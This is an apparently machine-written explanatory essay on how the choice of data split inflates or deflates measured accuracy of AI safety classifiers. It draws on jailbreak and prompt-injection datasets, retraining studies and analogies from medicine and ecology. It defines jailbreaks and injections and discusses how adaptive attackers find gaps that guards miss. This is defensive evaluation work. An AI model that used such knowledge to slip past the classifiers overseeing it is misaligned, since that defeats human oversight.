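# Splitting safety benchmarks by scenario or by example: how the choice changes what a test shows

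## How a test split works and what can leak across it

A safety classifier is a program that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block the harmful text. To measure how well it works, developers divide a labelled dataset in two, train the classifier on one part and test it on the other. The test score is meant to estimate how well the classifier will do on text it has never seen. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the developers divide the data, and above all on whether reworded versions of one situation can end up in both parts. Some researchers find a random division adequate, while others insist on keeping all versions of a situation in the same part. Still others hold that no fixed test set is enough, because attackers change what they send once a defence is in place.

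### One request, ten wordings

In a dataset, an example is one labelled row, such as a prompt with the label "harmful". A scenario is the underlying situation, request or attack idea that rows share. Ten prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions in different ways, such as a tutorial, a numbered list or a question from a chemistry student, are ten examples of one scenario. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

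A random split assigns each row to training or test independently, regardless of its scenario. With the usual 80% of rows in training, the chance that all ten wordings of a scenario end up on the same side is about 11%.

K-fold cross-validation tests every row once. The developer divides the dataset into k parts, called folds, and trains k classifiers, each on all folds but one. The developer then tests each classifier on the fold left out of its training. Group k-fold assigns whole scenarios to folds instead of single rows, so no classifier is tested on one of a scenario's ten wordings after training on another. Any split that keeps scenarios whole, with or without folds, is called a held-out scenario split.

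Leave-one-dataset-out splits by a coarser unit, the whole dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled public datasets, trained on all but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used a stricter version that held out one source of attacks and one source of harmless text at the same time.

| Way of splitting | Where the ten wordings go | Other wordings in training when one comes up in the test |
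|---|---|---|
| Random split, 80% in training | About eight in training, two in the test | Seven or so |
| Five-fold cross-validation | About two in each fold | Seven or so |
| Group five-fold | All ten in one fold | None |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | All ten in the test, along with the rest of their dataset | None, unless another dataset repeats the request |

### What the classifiers look for, and how to score them

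The two main kinds of safety classifier are guard models and activation probes. A guard model is a language model, or a smaller text classifier, that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark prompts, replies or an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, that takes as input a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes a prompt. The two can be combined. Narendra put probes on the middle layers of four guard models and took the probe's answer before the guard had written its own.

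The harmful text can be a plain request for something dangerous, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack on a model's own safety training that aims to get content the model learned to refuse. Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and it works because models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. The attacker can type the text in as a user (direct injection) or plant it in an email, web page or document that the model will read later (indirect injection). Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. For example, text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training does not teach the bot to refuse such a recommendation.

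Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested a classifier on 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. The classifier caught 533 of the attacks, so its recall, the share of harmful examples it catches, was 65.7%. It wrongly flagged 24 of the harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples it flags, was 5.7%. Its accuracy, the share of all examples it gets right, was 75.4%, but a rule calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66% on the same data.

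Recall and false-positive rate depend on the threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes it convenient for comparing classifiers but less so for deciding whether to use one. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, built two test sets on which a classifier has the same AUC (0.934), recall (68%) and false-positive rate (4%). The classifier's alarms are right 94% of the time on the set where half the cases are positive, but only 47% of the time on the set where 5% are. Most prompts a guard receives in ordinary use are harmless, so the lower figure is closer to what an operator would see.

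### How often a test row has a sibling in training

Leakage is information about the test examples that reaches the classifier in training and would not be available in use. It can happen in many ways, such as when a developer picks features or sets a threshold after looking at the test examples. With reworded prompts, leakage comes from near-duplicates, which are examples so close in wording or meaning that knowing the answer to one reveals the answer to the other.

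Leakage across a split is easy to confuse with two related problems, contamination and shortcuts. Contamination is leakage at an earlier stage, when the benchmark's items, or rewordings of them, are already in the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. No way of splitting the benchmark removes it, because the model was trained on the items before the split. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with harm, such as the formatting of one dataset. Even a dataset with no near-duplicates can contain shortcuts that inflate the score.

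How much near-duplicates matter depends first on how often they straddle the split, and for a random split this is a short calculation. Call the other rows of the same scenario a row's siblings. Suppose a scenario has m rows and each goes to training with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Now pick a row that landed in the test. Each of its m − 1 siblings is also in the test with probability 0.2, so all of them are there with probability 0.2^(m−1). In every other case at least one sibling is in training:

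chance of a sibling in training = 1 − 0.2^(m−1)

This probability is 80% for a scenario with two rows, 96% for three rows, and about 99.99995% for ten rows.

Cross-validation makes this leakage worse, though it looks more thorough than a single split. Ten-fold cross-validation puts 90% of the rows in training, which raises the chance that a test row from a pair has its sibling in training from 80% to 90%. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests one row at a time and trains on the rest, raises it to 100% for every row that has a sibling. Averaging over many random splits doesn't fix the problem because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition makes an estimate more stable without changing what is being estimated.

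Real datasets mix large and small scenarios, and the large ones hold a bigger share of the examples than their number suggests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, includes 200 harm-related queries and an audit of their overlap. The audit sorts the queries into 162 groups. Only ten groups (6%) have more than one member, but those ten hold 48 of the queries, including 12 in the largest group. *FUSE* does not train a classifier on these queries. If someone did, using a random 80:20 split, about 23% of the test queries would have a near-duplicate in training.

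### The seen share

The seen share, s, is a more useful number than the sibling rate. It is the share of examples, in a test or in actual use, whose scenario also occurred in training. Accuracy then breaks into two parts.

score = s × (accuracy on seen scenarios) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new scenarios)

Suppose a classifier gets 99% right on scenarios it saw in training and 75% on new ones. Akhi's classifier showed a similar gap, scoring 100% on a random split and 75.5% with three attack types held out. If every scenario has ten wordings, a random split makes s, the share of test prompts from seen scenarios, practically 1, and the developer reports 0.99. A held-out scenario split makes s equal to 0, and the developer reports 0.75. If 60% of prompts in deployment come from seen scenarios, the classifier's accuracy there is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.894. The random split therefore overestimates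 deployment accuracy by about ten points and the held-out split underestimates it by about 14, even though both scores were calculated correctly.

The random-split score also rises with the number of wordings per scenario. With two wordings of each scenario, s is 0.8 and the same classifier scores 0.942. With three, it scores 0.980. A team can therefore raise its published score by adding paraphrases of existing requests, without changing how the classifier handles either kind of prompt.

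One can also use the formula to find the seen share that a target accuracy requires. A developer who needs 95% accuracy in use, and has measured 0.99 on seen scenarios and 0.75 on unseen ones, needs a seen share of at least 0.83. Somebody with access to the traffic logs could at least try to estimate whether real use meets that threshold.

This model is exact for a single test, because accuracy is an average over rows, but it is a simplification when the two accuracies are applied to the world outside the test. Accuracy on seen scenarios varies, because a prompt with nine close variants in training is easier than a prompt with one distant variant. New scenarios vary even more, from an unfamiliar topic in a familiar format to a kind of attack that nobody had invented when the dataset appeared.

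The formula also works for recall if s is the seen share among harmful examples, and for the false-positive rate if s is the seen share among harmless ones. These two shares need not be equal, since harmless traffic may look much the same from month to month while attackers look for wording that the guard does not know. The formula fails for AUC because AUC is an average over pairs, and a pair can combine a harmful prompt from a seen scenario with a harmless prompt from a new one.

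Much of the disagreement over splits is about s, the share of real traffic that comes from new scenarios. People who are content with a random split are in effect assuming that traffic mostly repeats the training data, while those who insist on holding out scenarios expect many new ones or want to know the score on the traffic where the classifier is weakest. If attackers learn what gets blocked and move on, s isn't fixed, and accuracy on new scenarios falls as they get better at finding the gaps. Baygin and colleagues give the standard advice, which is to decide what will be new when the model is in use and hold out that unit. This is harder for a guard than for most models because people who want it to fail partly determine both the share of new scenarios and how those scenarios differ from the old ones.

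### How much safety data repeat themselves

Safety datasets have far more than one row per scenario, so the choice between a random split and a held-out scenario split makes a difference. With only one row per scenario, s would be 0 under both splits.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every prompt in AdvBench with every other and counted those with a close match. They measured closeness as the cosine similarity (at most 1) of averaged token embeddings, which are numerical representations of the pieces of text a model reads. As a baseline, they used equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to another, and at 0.99, over 11% are almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, against nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench, another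 common set of harmful requests, has less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, against 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample.

The sibling formula can be used with these counts to estimate how many test prompts have a near-duplicate in training. At the 0.85 bar, at least 89% of AdvBench's prompts have a close match, and a random 80:20 split puts at least one match in training at least 80% of the time. So at least 71% of the AdvBench prompts in the test would have a near-duplicate in training. At the 0.95 bar, the same reasoning gives at least 36%, which is still a large share. This lower figure is safer because some of the matches at 0.85 are likely to be false. AdvBench consists of short, similarly built commands, and averaged embeddings probably rate two such commands as similar even when their requests differ. GSM8K's longer and more varied stories may be less affected.

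The way AdvBench's prompts were generated may explain their repetition. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the set, a language model generated the prompts ten at a time, each time from five examples sampled from a small pool that the researchers had written by hand. A model working repeatedly from the same pool may well return to the same few ideas.

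Researchers have worked around the duplicates in AdvBench by using a smaller set of prompts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on a 50-request subset from earlier work, chosen to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. The subset is less than a tenth the size of the original. It is sensible for testing attacks on a chatbot, but 50 prompts are very few for training a classifier, so people who train classifiers have more reason to keep the full set.

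Prompt-injection data contain repetition on a larger scale. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into 868,374 records, of which 423,876 (48.8%) were exact duplicates. Removing these left 444,498. Where the text allowed, they also separated each attack's reusable template from its specific demand, and found 63,529 distinct templates. Deleting exact copies, the usual first step in cleaning a dataset, therefore leaves many rows that share a template.

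The one direct measurement of siblings in a classifier's own split also involves templates. Akhi built most of the dataset by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting a harmful or harmless instruction. After a random 90:10 split, 70.1% of the held-back rows shared their first 50 characters with a row in training. This is a rough measure because these prompts open with the task, such as "summarise the following", and the harmful part comes later. Two rows with the same opening can carry different instructions and even opposite labels, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the attacks were familiar to the classifier.

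Either the request or the attack around it can repeat across examples. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end to confuse the model. The study replaced them with 850 different requests, each inside the same attack template. These count as 850 scenarios if a scenario is defined by the request, but as one if it is defined by the attack idea, and the seen share changes accordingly.

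Some prompts are repeated across datasets, and leave-one-dataset-out testing cannot remove that repetition. Narendra found close paraphrases in other datasets for about 15% of prompts in AdvBench, 10% in HarmBench and 3.5% in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and therefore left AdvBench and HarmBench out of the experiments. Fomin kept both and found exact duplicates across datasets for 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless. The two results are compatible because a paraphrase is not an exact copy. A harmless prompt that appears in two datasets stays in training when only one of them is held out, so even this stricter test includes some prompts the classifier has already seen. The overlap is most direct among harmless prompts, which determine the false-positive rate.

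## The case for splitting at random by example

The right way to split a dataset depends on how people will use the classifier. Suppose a company labels a random sample of the prompts its chatbot received last month, trains a classifier on a random 80% of them and tests it on the rest. If next month's prompts come from the same mix, the test prompts are a fair sample of those the classifier will see in use. Many test prompts will have near-duplicates in the training set, but so will many of next month's prompts. Removing the near-duplicates would make the test harder than classifying next month's prompts.

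Suppose the traffic consists of 1,000 equally common scenarios and the company trains on 2,000 prompts. The chance that a new prompt's scenario never came up in training is (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000, or about 13.5%, so next month's seen share is about 0.865. The test has the same seen share because its prompts are also drawn at random from the traffic. If the guard again gets 99% right on seen scenarios and 75% on new ones, it will score about 95.8% both in the test and in use. With a held-out scenario split, the score would be 75%. A random split reproduces the seen share without anyone having to estimate it. This is more or less a theorem, and the disagreement is over how often real data meet its conditions.

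### Little's defence, from medicine

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017) that developers should test diagnostic classifiers only on patients absent from the training data. Max Little, who had reviewed that paper, disagreed in a three-part exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

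Little models each record as an independent draw from a mixture of people. One person's records resemble each other, but they are independent once you know whose they are. Splitting such records at random gives training and test sets with the same distribution, which the standard theory of cross-validation requires. Splitting by person breaks this requirement, so the test score no longer converges to the error rate for the mixture. As evidence that real data can look like this, Little used measurements from a study of Parkinson's disease and speech. Successive measurements from one person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), yet for the feature Little plotted, each person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's.

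Another, more practical objection is that holding out a person's data removes part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn, so the tested classifier is worse than the one that will be used. Likewise, in group five-fold cross-validation, each tested guard trains without a fifth of the scenarios, while the deployed guard trains on all of them.

Little also doubted that a different split fixes the underlying problem. If all the healthy volunteers in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can learn to detect age, and it will still do well on people who weren't in its training data. Worse, readers may trust the result because the researchers used the approved split. Little suggested trying both splits, treating an unexpected gap between the results as a sign of a confound, and then fixing the confound. For a guard, the equivalent of age would be a shortcut that all the harmful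 prompts share, which holding out scenarios would not reveal.

The model's weak point is its assumption that new records will come from the same mixture of people, which doesn't hold for a clinic that diagnoses strangers. Saeb and coauthors replied that a random split would let a classifier "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of a patient's nose, since nose length helps to identify the patient. Gaël Varoquaux, the third party to the exchange, thought the intended use should determine the split. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs a test on new patients, while a tool for tracking known patients can train on their past measurements if the test uses later ones. Varoquaux's rule seems right, and it matches the advice from Baygin and colleagues.

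### What the map-makers found

Ecologists have had the same argument about validating maps. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so some researchers validate a map by holding out whole regions. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) treated an existing map of Amazon forest biomass as the truth. They sampled 500 grid cells, trained a model to predict biomass from 28 environmental variables, and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the model's actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

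Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells were spread evenly or at random. When the cells were clustered, it overestimated the map's accuracy, because every test cell had training cells nearby and most of the map did not. The two methods that kept test cells far from training cells underestimated the accuracy under all three designs.

This supports random splits for data that resemble a random sample of the traffic, but many safety benchmarks resemble the clustered sample. Suppose the developer picks 250 of the same 1,000 scenarios and writes ten wordings of each. A random split now has a seen share of practically 1 and reports 99%. In use the seen share is only 0.25, and the guard gets 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 81% right. The random split's figure is therefore 18 points too high, while the held-out split's 75% is six points too low. So the case for random splitting depends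 on how the data were collected, and it is weakest when a language model or a template has expanded the set.

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation and added two cases, one with moderately uneven sampling and one with predictions for a new region. Random cross-validation suited only the randomly spread sample. Holding out blocks worked better for predictions in a new region but still overestimated the model's accuracy. They recommend choosing folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the places where people will use the map. For a guard, that would mean measuring how close live prompts are to the training set and building a test with the same mix of close and distant prompts.

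Wadoux and colleagues proposed collecting a separate probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection, instead of relying on cross-validation. An operator could do this by labelling a random sample of live prompts. But harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, too few to measure recall. The chances of selection need not be equal, though, so the operator could sample suspicious-looking prompts more heavily and correct for this with weights.

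Shulman (2026) was looking for leakage but accepts part of the case for random splits. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* studies models that predict the motion of a 27-gram drone from short windows of flight recordings. Shulman accepts that randomly assigned windows may sometimes measure interpolation, meaning prediction within flights the model already knows, and that such a score can be valid for that purpose while misleading people about a new flight. A benchmark may publish scores from both kinds of split if it labels them.

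Shulman's experiment gives less support to either side. Replacing a quarter of the training windows with windows from the test flights lowered the one-second prediction error by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95% interval for the difference just included zero, so the result failed the criterion Shulman had set in advance. This failure isn't evidence that the leakage is harmless, especially as the intervals at half a second and two seconds excluded zero.

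### Two thousand tables, one of them with groups

The broadest recent evidence comes from tabular data. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran 29 experiments on 2,047 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. In the core experiments, Roth evaluated a model twice on the same five folds with the same random seed, once correctly and once with a single deliberate mistake, and recorded the difference in AUC.

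Some textbook mistakes, such as rescaling the data before splitting them, barely changed AUC. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. A developer who worries about the split and then picks the guard with the best test score may be focusing on the less important problem.

Roth also compared random folds against training on the past and testing on the future. On the 14 non-financial datasets with genuine timestamps, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, after a correction for training-set size. Roth concludes that random cross-validation is adequate on typical benchmark datasets without temporal structure.

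The comparison between random folds and group folds is more relevant to guards, but Roth made it on only one of the 2,047 datasets. The task was to predict clicks on advertisements, grouped by advertisement, and random folds raised AUC by about 0.01. Roth could do little more because most public datasets lose their ID columns when people upload them. Other datasets in the collection may well contain repeated customers or patients whom nobody can now identify. Roth expects larger effects in clinical and shopping data, and leaves open whether any of the results carry over to text. A gap of 0.01 on one advertising dataset is very weak evidence that scenarios don't matter in safety data.

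Another of Roth's experiments is more relevant to reworded prompts, and it supports splitting by scenario. Roth put copies of test rows into the training data and found that the inflation in test scores grew with a model's ability to memorise single rows. It was smallest for naive Bayes, a very rigid method, and, at a 10% duplication rate, largest for unrestricted decision trees. Roth predicts that neural networks trained without safeguards against overfitting would be affected at least as much as random forests, which fell in the upper half of the range. Guard models are neural networks, and in AdvBench far more than 10% of the test rows are likely to have a near-duplicate in the training data.

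### Retraining turns new attacks into old ones

Defenders of random splits argue that guards are a special case because developers retrain them on new attacks, so an attack doesn't stay unseen for long. If nearly all harmful prompts in use rely on attacks the guard has already learned, a random split gives a score close to the guard's real performance.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. The researchers took six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher, and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example for other harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a guard on the results. The success rate of the same strategies on new requests fell by 99.6% on average. For altered strategies, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher,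 it fell by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks across both test sets succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with them. Rewordings that would inflate a random-split score are therefore very useful as training data.

This supports the retraining argument, within limits that Peng and colleagues set out. The developer has to notice the new attack quickly, and a single failure must not do great harm, because the fix arrives only after some attacks have succeeded. One example of an attack helps a lot against altered versions of it, but less than against the attack itself. The altered strategies kept 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with 0.4% for the unaltered ones.

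Later work has moved from a single update to repeated ones. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), one guard learned ten attacks in sequence and, when each round of training ran to completion, blocked every test prompt from the attack it had just learned. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues tested scheduled retraining, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With weekly retraining on its own past predictions, and no new human labels, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%.

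Piet and colleagues built the dataset in a way that favours this result. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a public website, which the researchers sampled by popularity and filled with different harmful requests. Each template therefore appears about 40 times on average, and once a detector has learned a template, its other uses are familiar. This may fairly represent people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. But on two families of automatically generated attacks that were not in the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful reply.

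*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a commercial product. It describes a system that has updated the security company Sangfor's guard since April 2026. Sangfor's manual process took between a few days and a couple of weeks per threat. The new system takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, and in two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Retraining starts only after staff have confirmed the threat and gathered at least 30 examples, so the 16 to 24 hours probably exclude any time the attack goes unnoticed.

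### When attackers choose the inputs

Retraining keeps the seen share high only if attackers keep using attacks that the guard has learned. Suppose a technique circulates evenly for 60 days. If the guard learns it after one day, 98% of the prompts that use it arrive after the update. With a two-week cycle, 77% do. But if attackers drop the technique when it stops working, nearly all the prompts that use it arrive before the update, however fast the update is, and the seen share among harmful prompts is close to zero. Fast retraining is still useful because it shortens the life of each technique and makes attackers find more of them, but the random-split score is no longer a good forecast. Piet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

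Real attackers are presumably a mixture of those who reuse known attacks and those who adapt, and the share who adapt can change while the guard stays the same. If recall is 99% on kinds of attack seen in training and 75% on new ones, the same figures as before, then a fall in the seen share from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers recall in use from 96.6% to 82.2%. The random-split score does not change, because it depends only on the dataset. Retraining can hide the fall. If the developer adds each new attack and its rewordings to the dataset and splits at random again, versions of the attack land in both the training and test sets, and the score returns to about 99% after every update.

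Running both kinds of split would at least show how much the choice changes the score. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls this current best practice because splitting by record overestimates performance and splitting by animal underestimates it. A guard may still do worse in use than the lower figure, because an attacker can look for prompts that are harder than any in the held-out scenarios. To find out whether the share of attacks that come from scenarios seen in training is falling, a developer needs dated attacks from a source that doesn't depend on the guard, such as public forums, and has to test the guard on each new batch before training on it.

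## The case for holding out whole groups, from other fields

A random split gives a good estimate of live performance when live data repeat the training data as often as the test data do. Researchers who work with patients, radio recordings or social-media posts often can't assume this, because people will use their classifiers on patients, flights and authors that are not in the dataset. Their rule is to hold out whatever unit will be new in use. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* applies this rule to new patients, later records from known patients, and new clinics. A tool that will move to another clinic needs a test on a clinic left out of training. For a guard, the new unit might be a request, an attack technique or a whole source of prompts.

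Ordinary cross-validation treats records as independent, but in a diagnostic dataset all of one person's records share a label, so a classifier can get the diagnosis right just by recognising the person. Saeb and colleagues give a made-up example with four people. The two healthy ones walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, since a rule that slow walkers are ill gets the slow healthy person and the fast patient wrong. But if each person has ten records and the split is random, the training data for a test record at 0.4 metres per second usually includes others at exactly that speed, all labelled healthy, and the classifier scores 100%.

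Dependence between examples also reduces the effective size of a test set. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Suppose a guard's test set has 50 wordings of each of 20 scenarios, and the guard gets all wordings of a scenario right or all of them wrong. If it scores 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or 9.7 points. With 1,000 independent prompts, it would be 1.4 points. A held-out scenario split with few scenarios can therefore give an unbiased estimate that is too imprecise to be much use.

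### Phones, sensors and patients

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each of its 10,299 records covers 2.56 seconds of movement. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to identify the activity in each record. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2% regardless of how many people or folds they used. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds.

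Little's objection that holding people out weakens the classifier may explain much of the 27%, because that classifier was trained on only one person, but it can't explain much of the 7%, because those classifiers were trained on 29 of the 30 people. Everyone in this dataset performed all six activities, so recognising the person would not reveal the label. The classifier presumably benefited from training on other examples of that same person climbing stairs, so leakage can occur even when the rows in a group have different labels.

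They used a simulation to compare both estimates with the true error. Each simulated record combined a disease effect, a personal offset that was constant across that person's records, and record-to-record variation. They simulated groups of 4 to 32 people and trained each classifier on half of the data, which meant half of the people when they split by person. They then tested it on the other half and on ten new people. Splitting by person gave an error close to the true one, and splitting by record gave one far too low. The discrepancy shrank as the number of people grew, because it is harder to tell many people apart than a few. They assumed that the classifier would be used on new people, which Little questioned, so the simulation only shows how large the mistake is when that is true.

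Of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 made the mistake of splitting by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% for the papers that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Both groups received about the same number of citations.

### Drone recordings and a theory of the gap

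Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, works out when a random split should fail and by how much. The task is identifying a drone from its radio signals, whereas Shulman's other study deals with motion prediction. Public datasets contain a few long recordings cut into many short segments. Segments from one recording share a radio channel and background interference, which a classifier can use to recognise the recording.

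In Shulman's model there are two classes of drone, and each segment is a point in d dimensions:

segment = class average + recording offset + noise

The classes differ along only one dimension. The recording offset affects the other d − 1 dimensions and has no connection with the class, so it is useless for classifying a new recording. Under a random split, however, a classifier can use the offsets to memorise which recordings belong to which class. A theorem by Thomas Cover from 1965 gives the probability that a linear classifier can separate N points in p dimensions, for a given way of labelling them:

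C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × [sum of (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to p−1]

Here N is the number of recordings and p is d − 1. With d = 20, the probability is 100% for up to 19 recordings, 86% for 32, 50% for 38 and below 0.1% for 64. When separation is possible and the offsets are large compared with the noise, accuracy under a random split approaches 100%, regardless of how well the classifier would do on new recordings.

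Shulman tested this on simulated data with eight recordings per class and 50 segments per recording. The classes differed so little that even the best possible classifier would label only about 65% of segments from a new recording correctly. The table gives a random forest's accuracy, averaged over ten simulated datasets.

| Size of the recording offsets, relative to the noise | Random split | Whole recordings held out |
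|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

With no offsets to memorise, the two splits gave nearly the same score. When the offsets were large, the forest scored perfectly under the random split but did no better than guessing on new recordings. This 50-point gap is larger than the 35 points between a perfect score and the best possible score on new recordings, because the forest failed to find the one useful dimension among so many distracting ones. Adding recordings helped less than one might expect from the theorem. With 32 recordings per class, a linear classifier could almost never memorise them all, but the forest still scored 97.2% under a random split.

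Shulman compared two drone models, with four recordings each, from DroneRF, a public dataset of real recordings. The measure was macro-F1, the average over the classes of F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are right) in one number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 was 0.74 with segments split at random and 0.46, about chance level, with whole recordings held out. Shulman gives a narrow 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the lower score, but calculated it by resampling individual predictions. There are only eight independent recordings, so the real uncertainty is much larger. The drop is still hard to dismiss, although 0.46 is only a rough estimate.

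Many activation probes are linear, so Cover's theorem applies to them. Suppose a language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and different wordings of the same scenario produce similar activations. A linear probe could then fit almost any labelling of 4,096 scenarios, far more than AdvBench contains. Developers usually penalise large weights, which makes memorising harder. The theorem therefore shows only that a probe could memorise its training scenarios, and testing it on new scenarios would show whether it had.

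### Two authors behind most of the hate speech

Hate-speech detectors are forerunners of today's guards, and they had the same problem with authors that medical classifiers have with patients. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two detectors with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both used a popular collection of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and one of them had written 96% of the racist ones. The researchers calculated that a program that recognised only these two users would score 87%.

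Part of the inflation came from ordinary bugs. One team had learned its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had copied the hateful tweets before splitting, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Fixing these bugs lowered macro-F1 to 73% and 80%. When Arango and colleagues also kept each user's tweets on one side of the split and merged the two hateful classes, macro-F1 fell to 44% and 35%. The detectors then caught only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. These results reflect a poor dataset as well as a stricter test, because a detector trained mostly on the hate of two people has little chance to learn how other people express hate.

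To improve the data, the researchers then capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset, which left less than half as many tweets as before. On a third dataset, F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21% to 53% for one detector and from 22% to 62% for the other. So knowing the groups can help in building a training set as well as in testing.

The results also show a limit of holding out users. Macro-F1 was 78% and 76% on the improved dataset, where no user appeared in both the training and test sets, but only 52% and 54% on the third dataset. One likely reason is that the tweets added from the second dataset were all hateful, so any sign that a tweet came from there revealed its label. Holding out users doesn't remove that shortcut. The third dataset may also have defined hateful content differently.

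Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, found a similar limit across seven language tasks. They compared random splits with harder ones, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, or choosing test sentences as unlike the training sentences as possible. They also tested the same kinds of model on new text from similar sources, such as another newspaper or a later year. Random splits overestimated performance on the new text, by widely varying amounts. Even the splits designed for maximum difference overestimated it on four of the seven tasks. The choice of split could also change which system looked better. Removing one component from a program that labels parts of speech lowered its accuracy on random splits but slightly raised it on new text. They recommend using several independent test sets where possible, and deliberately difficult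 splits where not.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

Machine-learning researchers call a more general version of this problem domain generalization. A domain is a source or set of conditions, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing. The classifier trains on several domains and has to work on one that was not in its training data. Two benchmarks from 2020 helped make this a standard test.

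*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) held out each domain of seven image datasets in turn and trained models on the rest. It compared ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error, with eight methods designed to learn features that hold across domains. After 45,900 training runs, none of the eight beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. In the main comparison, ordinary training scored 67.0% and the best of the eight scored 67.2%.

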